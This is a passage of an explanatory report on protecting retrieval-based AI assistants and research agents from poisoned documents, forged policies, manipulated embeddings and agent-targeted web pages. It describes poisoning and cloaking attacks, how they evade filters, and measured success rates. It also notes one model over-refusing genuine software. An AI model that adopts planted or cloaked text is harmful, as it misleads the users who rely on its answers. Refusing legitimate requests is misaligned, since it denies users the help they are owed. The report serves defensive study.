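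Adding defences designed against poisoning did not restore the protection. TrustRAG, which groups passages by their embeddings and then looks for conflicts between them, reduced the success rate of the attack by Yang and colleagues from 72.2% to 48.0%. The attack by Nie and colleagues still succeeded 65 to 86% of the time against TrustRAG and three other defences.

### Signs inside the model

A planted text that reads normally may still have an unusual effect on the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers the model uses to work out the next word. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses patterns in these numbers to detect answers that are based on planted text. The check doesn't depend on clumsy wording, so it could catch texts that pass a fluency filter.

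RevPRAG requires access to the numbers a model computes internally, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Its tests also used attacks that others had already published, and a new kind of attack may leave a different pattern. An attacker with a copy of the same model and detector could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

Forged private facts may be harder to spot. If the pattern arises partly because a document contradicts what the model learned in training, a forged hotel limit might not cause a contradiction, since the model never learned the real limit. A genuine correction to a well-known fact could contradict the model's training just as a lie would.

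### Combining several checks

In TRIS, grouping is the first of three layers. The second removes any passage whose first 20 tokens are nearly the same as the question. In the third, a language model answers the question without documents and removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless there are signs of a genuine update. Bin Munir and colleagues switched the layers on and off to see what each contributed. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions. "Tuned" texts are those the attacker adjusted using a copy of the search model.

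| Layers in use | Standard planted texts | Tuned planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Grouping only | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap with the question only | 4% | about 71% |
| The model's own knowledge only | 68% | about 71% |
| Grouping and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Grouping and own knowledge | 11% | 27.8% |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% |

Using grouping and overlap together, the default setting, raised the share of correct answers under attack from 33% to 74%, compared with 76% without an attack. On the other two datasets, attack success fell from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%.

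Nearly all of the gain against standard texts comes from the overlap check, which an attacker can evade by rewording the question. In a further test with reworded texts, the check removed one passage per hundred questions. With the default setting, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA, and almost every reworded text still reached the top 50.

Adding the third layer lowered the 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but each question took 16 to 19 seconds longer. The third layer also sometimes removed good passages, which may be why all three layers together did worse than the first two against standard texts.

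The third layer relies on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after that training. The layer made no judgement on any of them and removed none of the 50 genuine passages. This is sensible, but it means the layer would add nothing when the question is about a company's hotel limit. If the company had once trained the model on the old handbook, the layer might even reject the new page for contradicting the old limit of 200 euros.

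TRIS was not clearly better than older defences. In smaller tests of 30 questions, TrustRAG did about as well when its own knowledge check was on. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know which embedding model is used for grouping or what the thresholds are.

### Guarantees from separate answers

All the defences so far depend on recognising planted text. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe RobustRAG, which assumes that a few retrieved passages are bad and limits the harm they can do, without trying to identify them. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it. Software then combines the answers.

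With multiple-choice questions, it can simply count votes. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the hotel limit, and an attacker controls two of them. The two planted passages push the two lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten, which leaves eight genuine votes. Let *a* be the number of genuine votes for the leading answer, *b* the number for the runner-up and *k′* the number of planted passages. The attacker does most damage by giving every planted vote to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

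a − b > k′

Here k′ is 2, so the leading answer needs a lead of at least three among the genuine passages.

| Genuine votes for 150 | Genuine votes for 200 | No answer | Worst result after two planted votes | Is 150 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 to 4 for 150 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 4 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 to 1 for the attacker's answer | No |

In the first row, the answer will be 150 whatever the two planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. This guarantee covers only this question and holds only if the attacker plants no more than two passages. It protects the answer that most of the genuine passages give, even if that answer is wrong. If five of the eight came from copies of last year's handbook, the vote would reliably produce 200.

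In daily use, nobody knows which votes are genuine, so the software can only count all ten. If at most two are planted, an answer that leads by three or more must also lead among the genuine votes, because it would still be ahead after losing two. In the first row, the attack leaves the right answer ahead by only one vote, so the operator can't tell from the count that it is right.

Answers in free text are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. A second method combines the model's word probabilities across passages as the model writes.

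Xiang and colleagues calculated that, with one planted passage in ten, they could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. This is a weaker attack than the one in the example. Many of the remaining answers may also survive a real attack, but that is not guaranteed. In one test on news questions, the keyword method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system, so the protection did not reduce accuracy there. Actual attacks with one planted passage succeeded at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system.

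The guarantee disappears when half or more of the passages are bad. If five of ten passages are planted, the genuine ones can only tie the vote, even if they all agree. This explains why RobustRAG reduced the success of Yang and colleagues' strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%. They had planted five texts per question and kept five passages, of which about four were planted on average. Xiang and colleagues had web search in mind, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results, and they never claimed protection when an attacker does. On a company drive where anyone can upload files, an attacker can easily fill the top ten.

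The last row of the table shows the more common problem for company documents. Only one genuine page states the hotel limit, and the other seven genuine passages do not mention it. Two planted pages outvote the real one, and a single planted page would tie with it. Retrieving more passages would not help, because no other genuine page states the limit. Voting also works poorly when an answer needs facts from several passages, since no single passage contains the whole answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but leave this to later work.

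### A false page that looks like a true one

The forged policy page could be a copy of the real one with 150 changed to 400. The two pages would be equally fluent and match the question equally well, so neither a filter nor a reranker would favor the real one, and the model couldn't check the figure against what it learned in training. If both pages reach the prompt, software can detect that they disagree but can't determine which one is correct.

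Xu and colleagues observe that many published defences acting during or after retrieval assume that planted text looks unusual, but newer planted text reads naturally and fits the corpus around it.

Stricter consistency checks would also flag genuine updates. When the finance department lowers the limit, the new page contradicts every older page, every summary made from them and perhaps the model's own memory, just as a forged page would. A statement that the page replaces the earlier policy would not prove it genuine, because a forger can write the same statement and put the finance department's name at the top.

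## What can a record of origin prove?

A record of origin provides evidence that the text of a policy page alone can't. Four cryptographic techniques make such a record hard to fake, but each proves less than people often assume.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing 150 to 400 in the handbook page gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. If the company recorded the page's hash in April and gets the same hash today, the text is unchanged. But a hash contains no information about the author, and if a forger can replace both the page and the recorded hash, the forged page will pass the check.

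A hash tree, or Merkle tree, gives a whole collection one fingerprint. Software hashes every chunk, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any chunk changes the root. Checking one chunk requires only one other hash from each level of the tree, or 25 hashes for the 21 million Wikipedia chunks that Lewis and colleagues used. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) applies this method to speech recordings and includes each chunk's position in its hash so that reordering can be detected, and the same method works for text.

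A digital signature uses two matching keys. The author signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, though that person may have stolen the key. The checker also has to know whose key it is, usually from a certificate in which a trusted authority names the owner. Within a company, the IT department can instead keep a list of keys and their owners.

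To create a trusted timestamp, an independent service signs the text's hash together with the current time. This proves that the text existed by then, but the text could be much older. Last year's handbook, for example, can be timestamped today. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) used a trusted timestamp for its study plan. Readers can recompute the plan's hash and read the signed time offline, without the researchers' help.

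These three techniques can't show that everyone received the same document. A dishonest administrator with access to the signing keys could give auditors a signed page with a limit of 150 euros and give the assistant one with a limit of 400. An append-only public log makes this much harder to hide. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design called SCITT. An issuer sends a signed statement to a log service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt proving that the statement is there. Anyone can check the receipt offline. Nobody may change, delete or reorder entries, and everyone with access must see the same sequence. A confidential handbook can stay private, because the log needs only its hash.

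The log helps only if the assistant refuses pages without a receipt and somebody reads the entries. Otherwise the administrator could leave the 400-euro page out of the log, or log it and hope nobody notices. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that an issuer can register a false statement, since registration proves only who issued it.

### A provenance record for the hotel limit

The new hotel policy could have the following record, in which all the details are invented.

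| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Document | Travel policy, hotel limits |
| Version | 7, replaces version 6 |
| Author | M. Costa, Finance |
| Approver | Head of Finance |
| Hash of the file | 9f3a…c41e |
| Valid | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
| Applies to | All cities except those in Annex B |
| Signatures | Author and approver, covering every field above |
| Timestamp | 30 March 2026, 14:05, covering both signatures |
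| Log receipt | Entry 18,204 |
| Processing | Parsed on 31 March with parser 3.2, cut into 5 chunks with root hash 27b0…e85d, embedded with model E; signed by the indexing service |

Different parts of the record expose different kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Someone changes 150 to 400 in the file | The hash of the file |
| The forger also replaces the hash in the record | The signatures |
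| The forger signs the new record with another key | The company's list of keys |
| Someone alters a chunk after indexing | The root hash of the chunks |
| Someone puts version 6 back, unaltered | Its validity dates, or the newer entry in the log |
| Finance signs a page in June and dates it March | The timestamp |
| An administrator shows auditors a different signed page | The log |
| The author and the approver sign a wrong limit | Nothing in the record |

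The last case can happen by mistake. Suppose management decided on 150 euros, the author typed 510, and the approver signed without reading closely. The wrong amount would pass every check. A dishonest author could also enter it on purpose. A second signature makes both the mistake and the fraud less likely, and some systems require more signatures. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a design in which a single key holder can add new text but several editors must sign any change to existing text. Even that design did not stop a validly signed set of documents that contained poisoned text.

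The processing steps in the record are also only claims until someone checks them. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) tested packages that combine a professional report with its sources, hashes and signatures from a producer and an approver. The hashes in all four packages matched the files, but Rhodes and Kang point out that this does not establish the approver's identity or the accuracy of the facts. They add that an author's list of sources does not prove how they produced the report. An auditor can check the handbook's processing by running the same parser on the signed file and comparing the chunks.

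A true statement can also mislead outside its original context. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026) gives the example of a government procurement application that cites a research partnership, properly signed by a recognised research council. The partnership was real but had ended six months earlier. This is why the signatures in the sample record cover the validity dates and the list of cities. These dates and cities help only if software compares them with the date and city of each claim, as the earlier tests with revoked but authentic policies showed.

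### Where the record gets lost

The finance department's signature covers the bytes of a PDF, but the assistant reads chunks of text that a parser extracted from it. The extracted text and each chunk have different hashes from the PDF, so the original signature can't verify them directly.

Many systems keep very little information that could restore the connection. The ordinary pipeline in *LARAG* (2026) stores only a file path and an identifier with each chunk. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) describes how chunking historical sources can cut off qualifying clauses and separate footnotes from their main text, and how different editions of a book can mix in one index. A link to the book would still look like a proper citation despite these problems.

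Besides its version and validity dates, each chunk should therefore carry its page, its position on the page and the hashes linking it to the signed root. *RAGit* (2026), a tool for comparing retrieval set-ups, keeps page boundaries through parsing and links every chunk to its source pages. For legal documents, *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) proposes starting every chunk with a 150-character summary of the whole document. This helps the search find the right document, but the summary can't replace the record of origin because a language model writes it.

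Summarising and copying break the connection to the source more thoroughly because they create new text. If the assistant writes "hotels up to 150 euros" in its notes, no calculation on that sentence can trace it back to the handbook, so the note, like a saved answer, needs a list of its sources. A cautious rule would also make a summary expire as soon as any of its sources expires.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a vocabulary for such links. It describes entities (such as a page or a chunk), activities (such as an indexing run) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In PROV's terms, the note "was derived from" chunk 3, and an indexing run "generated" chunk 3 from version 7 of the policy. A shared vocabulary lets different programs read the same history. PROV does not protect that history from forgery, so someone still has to sign it.

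### Signed embeddings

Embedding search compares lists of numbers, not text, so someone who alters the stored numbers can change which page the assistant retrieves without changing a word of the handbook. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used systems for storing embeddings, including Pinecone, Weaviate and Chroma. None had a built-in check that the embeddings were unaltered or came from a trusted source.

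Wanger proposes VectorPin, a defence in which the service that computes an embedding immediately signs a small record containing the hash of the source text, the hash of the embedding, the name of the embedding model and the time. Software can check just the signature at each search and recompute the hashes during a nightly audit. The software reports different faults separately because they need different responses. An altered embedding may indicate an attack, so the operator should quarantine it, while a changed source text may only mean that nobody has embedded the new version yet.

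VectorPin protects an embedding only after the service has signed it. An attacker who steals the key, controls the signing service or changes the document beforehand can still get a valid record. The record also stays valid if someone copies it, together with its text and embedding, to another collection. For example, someone could copy last year's hotel policy from an archive into the live index. To prevent this, an operator can add the collection and record numbers to the signed fields.

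Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied dishonest signers. They tested knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of text and precomputed embeddings for offline devices. A dishonest publisher can pair a harmless text with an embedding that does not represent it. Reviewers who read the text will find nothing wrong, and the signature will be valid.

The device could compute the embedding itself and compare, but the two results often differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, and different machines add the numbers in different orders. A device that accepts small differences gives the publisher some room to cheat. Suppose the angle between a question's embedding and the right page's is 40 degrees, and the closest wrong page is at 43. The margin is 3 degrees. If the device accepts embeddings up to 3.6 degrees away from its own, the publisher can move the wrong page to 39.4 degrees, where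 it ranks first. The share of questions at risk is

HR(τ) = (number of questions with m(q) < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

Here m(q) is the margin for question q, and τ is the lowest cosine similarity the device accepts. A τ of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees. The formula applies to questions where the right page ranks first when all embeddings are honest. An operator can calculate the result from past questions and honest embeddings, without simulating an attack.

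Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested five text collections and found that a tolerance no larger than rounding error put up to 5.5% of questions at risk, or at most 1.2% when exact duplicates were excluded. A tolerance wide enough to accept embeddings from a compressed version of the same model put 98 to 100% at risk. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, tampering within that wider tolerance reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%.

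Their solution is to compare coarsely rounded versions of the embeddings and then use the device's own version. It accepted every honest embedding in their samples on three types of computer. But the device has to embed every text itself, which took about 29 minutes for 950 passages on the Raspberry Pi. Publishers supply ready-made embeddings to avoid that work. A company with an ordinary server can ignore supplied embeddings and compute its own.

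### How far the standards reach

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, maintains a standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Each credential contains statements about a file's history, a hash that ties them to the file, and a signature. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), a valid credential does not mean that the history it contains is true.

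The standard has mostly been used for images and video, but version 2.3 added plain text (C2PA, 2026). A plain text file has no separate place for a record, so the standard encodes each byte of the record as one of 256 invisible characters in the text. Unicode, the standard for digital text, provides these characters to select variant forms of a visible character. In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA's method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. They suggest that the EU's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, may have created pressure for such a scheme.

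Version 2.4 offers two alternatives: a readable block in a comment or at the top of a file, and a tag in a web page's code. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also supports both.

The invisible version of the credential works poorly with retrieval. It sits at the end of the text, so most chunks lose it when the text is split. Its hash covers the whole text, so it can't verify a single chunk even if it stays attached. An operator who strips invisible characters to remove hidden instructions will also strip the credential. Software should therefore check the credential before parsing the text and copy the result into each chunk's record.

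C2PA also has security problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and found that an attacker can replace a credential's timestamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Software that checks credentials does not have to look for revoked certificates. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. Signers can prevent some of these failures by adding timestamps and certificate checks, but the standard does not require either.

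C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, but gives no separate figure for text. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* cites a growing public list of products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Golaszewski and colleagues caution that this certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

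SCITT is at an earlier stage. Its architecture became a proposed internet standard in June 2026. In late November, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a status page of the Internet Engineering Task Force, listed 39 related documents, about half of them on AI agents or models. Nearly all are drafts, which anyone can submit, so they show interest in SCITT, not that it is being used.

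Signatures combined with public logs are already in everyday use for software. When Encypher released its C2PA library on PyPI, the main site for Python software, PyPI published a signed record that identifies the source code and an entry, numbered above 1.7 billion, in a public log run by the Sigstore project. Such a record shows where a package came from, but the package may still contain faulty code. Retrieval systems could use the same method for company documents, but Wanger's survey found a lack of built-in checks, which suggests that few do.

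### Do signatures favour large publishers?

The World Privacy Forum objects that C2PA lets certified authorities decide which signals count as trusted, and that a missing credential can lower trust. A newspaper can pay staff to manage keys and certificates, but a volunteer who runs a website about Lisbon hotels may not have the time or money. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites a similar concern from the human rights group WITNESS about a divide between content with and without provenance. If an agent ranks signed pages first, it may overlook accurate unsigned pages.

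Signatures can also make false statements seem more trustworthy. Orban argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a sound one with weak signatures, because the valid cryptography reassures people. C2PA's supporters have sometimes encouraged this misplaced trust with promotional materials that, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, overstated what the credentials prove.

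Origin and reliability require separate judgements. A signature helps establish who is responsible for a page, but not whether that person is right. A missing signature leaves the origin open, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes about images, and is no evidence that the content is false. An agent could record the signer in one field and an assessment of the signer's reliability on the subject in another. Software that combines the two into a single "verified" badge would remove this distinction.

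How well a page's origin supports a claim also depends on what the claim is about. The finance department sets the hotel limit, so a current page that it has properly approved is very strong evidence of what the limit is. But the department has no special knowledge of which Lisbon hotels are quiet, so its signature would add little support to a claim that one of them is. Signed records are therefore most useful for a company's own rules. Large publishers have no advantage there, because the company can keep its own list of trusted keys.

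## How can web pages be checked?

Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon under 150 euros a night. The assistant can find the limit in the handbook, but it has to search the web for hotels. The company can keep a list of trusted keys for its own documents but not for every website, and anyone can write on many of those sites. A page may also change an hour after the assistant reads it, or its owner may show AI agents different text from what people see.

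A single bad page can greatly reduce an agent's accuracy. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave four models a search task in which the correct records were always available, then added one plausible document with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), whose tests included Google's Gemini Deep Research, one misleading document raised the average share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on a small artificial internet and found that they rarely searched further when sources disagreed and stayed highly confident when they were wrong. Operators therefore need checks that don't depend on the agent noticing that a page is wrong.

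### Pages that the public can write on

User-generated content, such as forum threads and wiki articles, is the easiest part of the web to tamper with. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how much research agents depend on it. The Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling an internet contract, to the open-source systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Each system turns a question into several web searches and writes a report with citations. Between 17 and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and five similar platforms.

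The same few pages kept turning up. For a page u and a set of questions on one topic, the researchers define recurrence as

ρ(u) = (number of questions for which the system retrieves u) / (number of questions on the topic)

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video's recurrence was 1. STORM retrieved 163 public pages for at least two questions on the same topic. Of these, 48 were about cancelling a Comcast contract and only one was about weight-loss supplements, where official health sites probably dominate the results. When recurrence is high, someone who writes on one page can reach many users without knowing how they will word their questions.

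To test this, Zhang and colleagues altered what the agents saw and left the live web unchanged. Whenever the most frequently retrieved public page for a topic appeared in an agent's search results, their software added about 13 words to it recommending an invented product or business. The agents mostly saw only the search engine's summary of each page, about 25 words long, because Reddit blocks simple programs from reading its threads.

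The chance that a report mentions the invented name depends on two steps:

P(mention) = P(page retrieved) × P(mention, given that the page was retrieved)

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports with the invented name, among those runs | Reports with the invented name, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

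The last column is the one that matters to users: altering one page affected 22 to 37% of reports. The higher figures of 38 to 51% apply only once the search has returned the page. (The paper's abstract describes them as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but its detailed results show that they are these conditional mention rates.)

Some features of the test helped the attacker. The researchers chose each page by looking at the agents' earlier searches, which an outsider could only approximate. They also put the added words directly into the summary, whereas a real search engine might pick other words from the page. No moderator could remove the added words, either. But the attack still worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads. The invented name appeared in 18 to 31% of reports when the researchers altered three pages per topic, adding about 130 words to the end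 of threads that were typically 1,000 words long.

The subject made a large difference. STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance company every time it retrieved the altered page, but it never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a medical supplements forum recognised that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there, and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of Co-STORM's reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

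All these reports came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so the rates may not hold for current products. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found large differences among 13 newer models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They placed fake pages among the top search results for 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology, and counted how often the agent recommended what the pages promoted. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

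A model that resists one kind of false recommendation may accept another. When asked which add-on to install for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented one in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on every time, but it also rejected the genuine software in eight of the ten cases when there was no attack, which can mislead users too.

Zhang and colleagues could not attack commercial research systems without posting false text on the real web, so they counted citations instead. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's system may select its sources more strictly, or it may read such pages without citing them, and citations alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

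### Should an agent avoid such pages?

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences, including fluency filters. These again tended to flag the wrong text, because the planted text was smoother than ordinary forum posts. The best of three fluency measures scored 0.675 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Checking the finished report didn't help either. Reports with the invented name were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the clean reports on the same topic answered differently worded questions. It would have been better to compare two clean reports on the same question. Even then, an operator who suspects a report has no clean version to compare it with, and a single added recommendation hardly changes the rest of the text.

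Another language model could check retrieved pages for manipulation. Screening only the public pages would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening all pages would add 33 to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but not how many planted texts the screening would catch.

The remaining option is to block the platforms. When Zhang and colleagues blocked all eight for Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Their abstract nevertheless states that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that their measures are insensitive to this kind of loss because the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes. They may be right, and a report on Lisbon hotels would presumably be worse without guests' opinions, but their data don't show it. The small drop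 in quality is weak evidence of harm, though if the measures are insensitive, it is also weak evidence that blocking is harmless.

An operator can decide whether to block forums based on the type of question. The assistant doesn't need a forum to find an exchange rate or a visa rule, so blocking forums for those questions loses nothing. For questions about noise at night, it could keep the forums and label information from them as unverified opinion. A list of eight platforms will miss many other sites where the public can post. Some of the reports counted as clean in the study cite Xfinity's own customer forum, which was not on the list.

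### When hardly anyone else has written about a subject

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, planted a false story on his own website, so blocking forums would not have stopped him. His article listed the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. He also found companies using the same trick for health products and financial advice.

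Germain's subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for it, so his page had no competition. A Business Insider reporter then tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris. Germain thinks his version appeared on more pages by then. One of them was his own BBC article, which explained that the story was false.

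Google has since added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its spam policy, which in March 2025 defined spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems in order to rank highly. Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates the change to 15 May 2026 and calls it a clarification. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links the change to the BBC's investigation and reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. This helps agents that search through Google, but only after Google has noticed the page, and a page like Germain's can take effect within a day.

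Governments can fill gaps like this on a much larger scale. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that publishes millions of articles a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues), a small study published that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots repeated such claims in only 5% of their answers. They referred to the network's sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the information was disputed.

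The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so neither percentage describes what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If they are right, the number of propaganda articles matters less than whether anyone else has covered the same story. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. The researchers rated credibility in general, so their results don't show how much of the non-credible material came from governments.

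A monitor could treat a small number of results as a warning. If only one site covers a claim, the assistant can say so instead of presenting the claim as settled.

### A different page for the agent

Everything so far assumes that an employee who opens the link will see the page the assistant read. But agents usually identify themselves to a website with a name such as ChatGPT-User, and the site can send different content depending on that name. Cloaking is the practice of showing different visitors different content in order to deceive them.

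Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, once under the name ChatGPT-User and once as an ordinary Chrome browser, with everything else the same. The ChatGPT-User requests got the same page as the Chrome requests from 74% of the sites, an altered page from 5% and a refusal from 21%.

Most refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real page-fetching service, which a site can recognise by its network address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' program when it claimed to be Anthropic's. A refusal still affects the answer, because the agent has to work from a block notice or do without the page. An operator should log refusals, since a hotel's own site may be missing from the assistant's research only because it refused the request.

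Finding altered pages is harder than it sounds. Advertisements, headlines and prices change between any two visits, so comparing two copies character by character would flag most of the web. The researchers therefore fetched each page as a browser before and after the agent's visit, and used the difference between those two copies as a measure of normal variation:

Δ = min( δ(browser₁, agent), δ(browser₂, agent) ) − δ(browser₁, browser₂)

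Here δ is the difference between two texts, measured as the share of five-word sequences that appear in only one of them. Suppose the two browser copies of a hotel page differ by 0.10 because the advertisements changed. If the agent's copy differs from the closer browser copy by 0.12, Δ is 0.02 and nothing looks wrong. If the agent's copy differs by 0.60, Δ is 0.50 and the site has probably treated the agent differently.

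The researchers made a third browser visit at a random moment to measure how large Δ gets by chance. They then set their thresholds so that such visits would trigger a false alarm on at most 1% of sites. Without this step, the method would have falsely flagged 7.2% of sites, more than the share that altered pages for ChatGPT-User. With a second measure that counts newly added text, the method found 97% of the differences the researchers had planted in test pages.

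For the assistant's purposes, δ can be too insensitive. Changing one price on a page of 1,000 words affects only five of its five-word sequences and gives a δ of about 0.01. A monitor used to track a price should compare the price itself.

Chen, Chen and Karray reviewed the candidates by hand and found text written for AI systems and hidden from people on only four sites. Three of these used it to address AI systems reading their documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a page with sponsored text from a bank, while people and Google's search crawler got the article without it. Far more sites try to influence agents openly. About 70 had a public llms.txt file with instructions for models on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend.

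### Checking one page

Suppose the assistant recommends a hotel because a web page described it as quiet and listed a price of 140 euros. A monitor can first check the page's web address. An encrypted connection confirms that the page came from the domain in that address, but not that the hotel owns the domain. An imitation site with an extra hyphen in its domain can also have a valid certificate. For a few important facts, the company can list the right domains in advance, such as the European Central Bank's for exchange rates. For a hotel, the monitor can look for the same web address in a source the site's owner doesn't control, such as the city's tourist office.

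Public registration records usually show when someone registered a domain. A domain registered three weeks ago deserves caution, but an old one may have a new owner. Google's spam policy describes people who buy expired domains for their reputation, and gives the example of affiliate marketing on what was once a government agency's site. It also describes advertisers who place pages on respected sites to benefit from those sites' reputation. The monitor should check whether the site's owner or subject has changed, and who wrote the page itself.

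Wikis such as Wikipedia keep every version of a page, with the time and account of each edit, so a monitor can record which version the assistant read and find when the sentence it used first appeared. If a new account added the sentence yesterday, the assistant should look for a better source. But age is only a weak sign of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which nobody exposed for more than a decade.

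Most websites publish no edit history, so the operator has to keep its own copy of each page. A useful snapshot contains the page as received, the text the parser extracted, the final address after any redirects, the time of retrieval, and the name the agent sent to identify itself. A hash and a trusted timestamp make later tampering with the snapshot evident, but they don't prove that the website sent this text, because the operator could have made up the page before hashing it.

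An archived copy provides outside evidence. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves web pages over time, and anyone can ask it to save one. If the assistant asks for this when it reads an important page, a third party will hold a copy from almost the same moment. Together with a fresh visit in a browser, the two copies can help explain a complaint. Suppose the employee arrives at the Aurora and has to pay 190 euros:

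| Price in the snapshot | Price in the archived copy from that day | Price in a browser now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 140 | 190 | The hotel raised the price later |
| 140 | 190 | 190 | The site may have shown the agent a different page |
| 190 | 190 | 190 | The assistant misread the page |
| 140 | 140 | 140 | The page is wrong or leaves out a charge |

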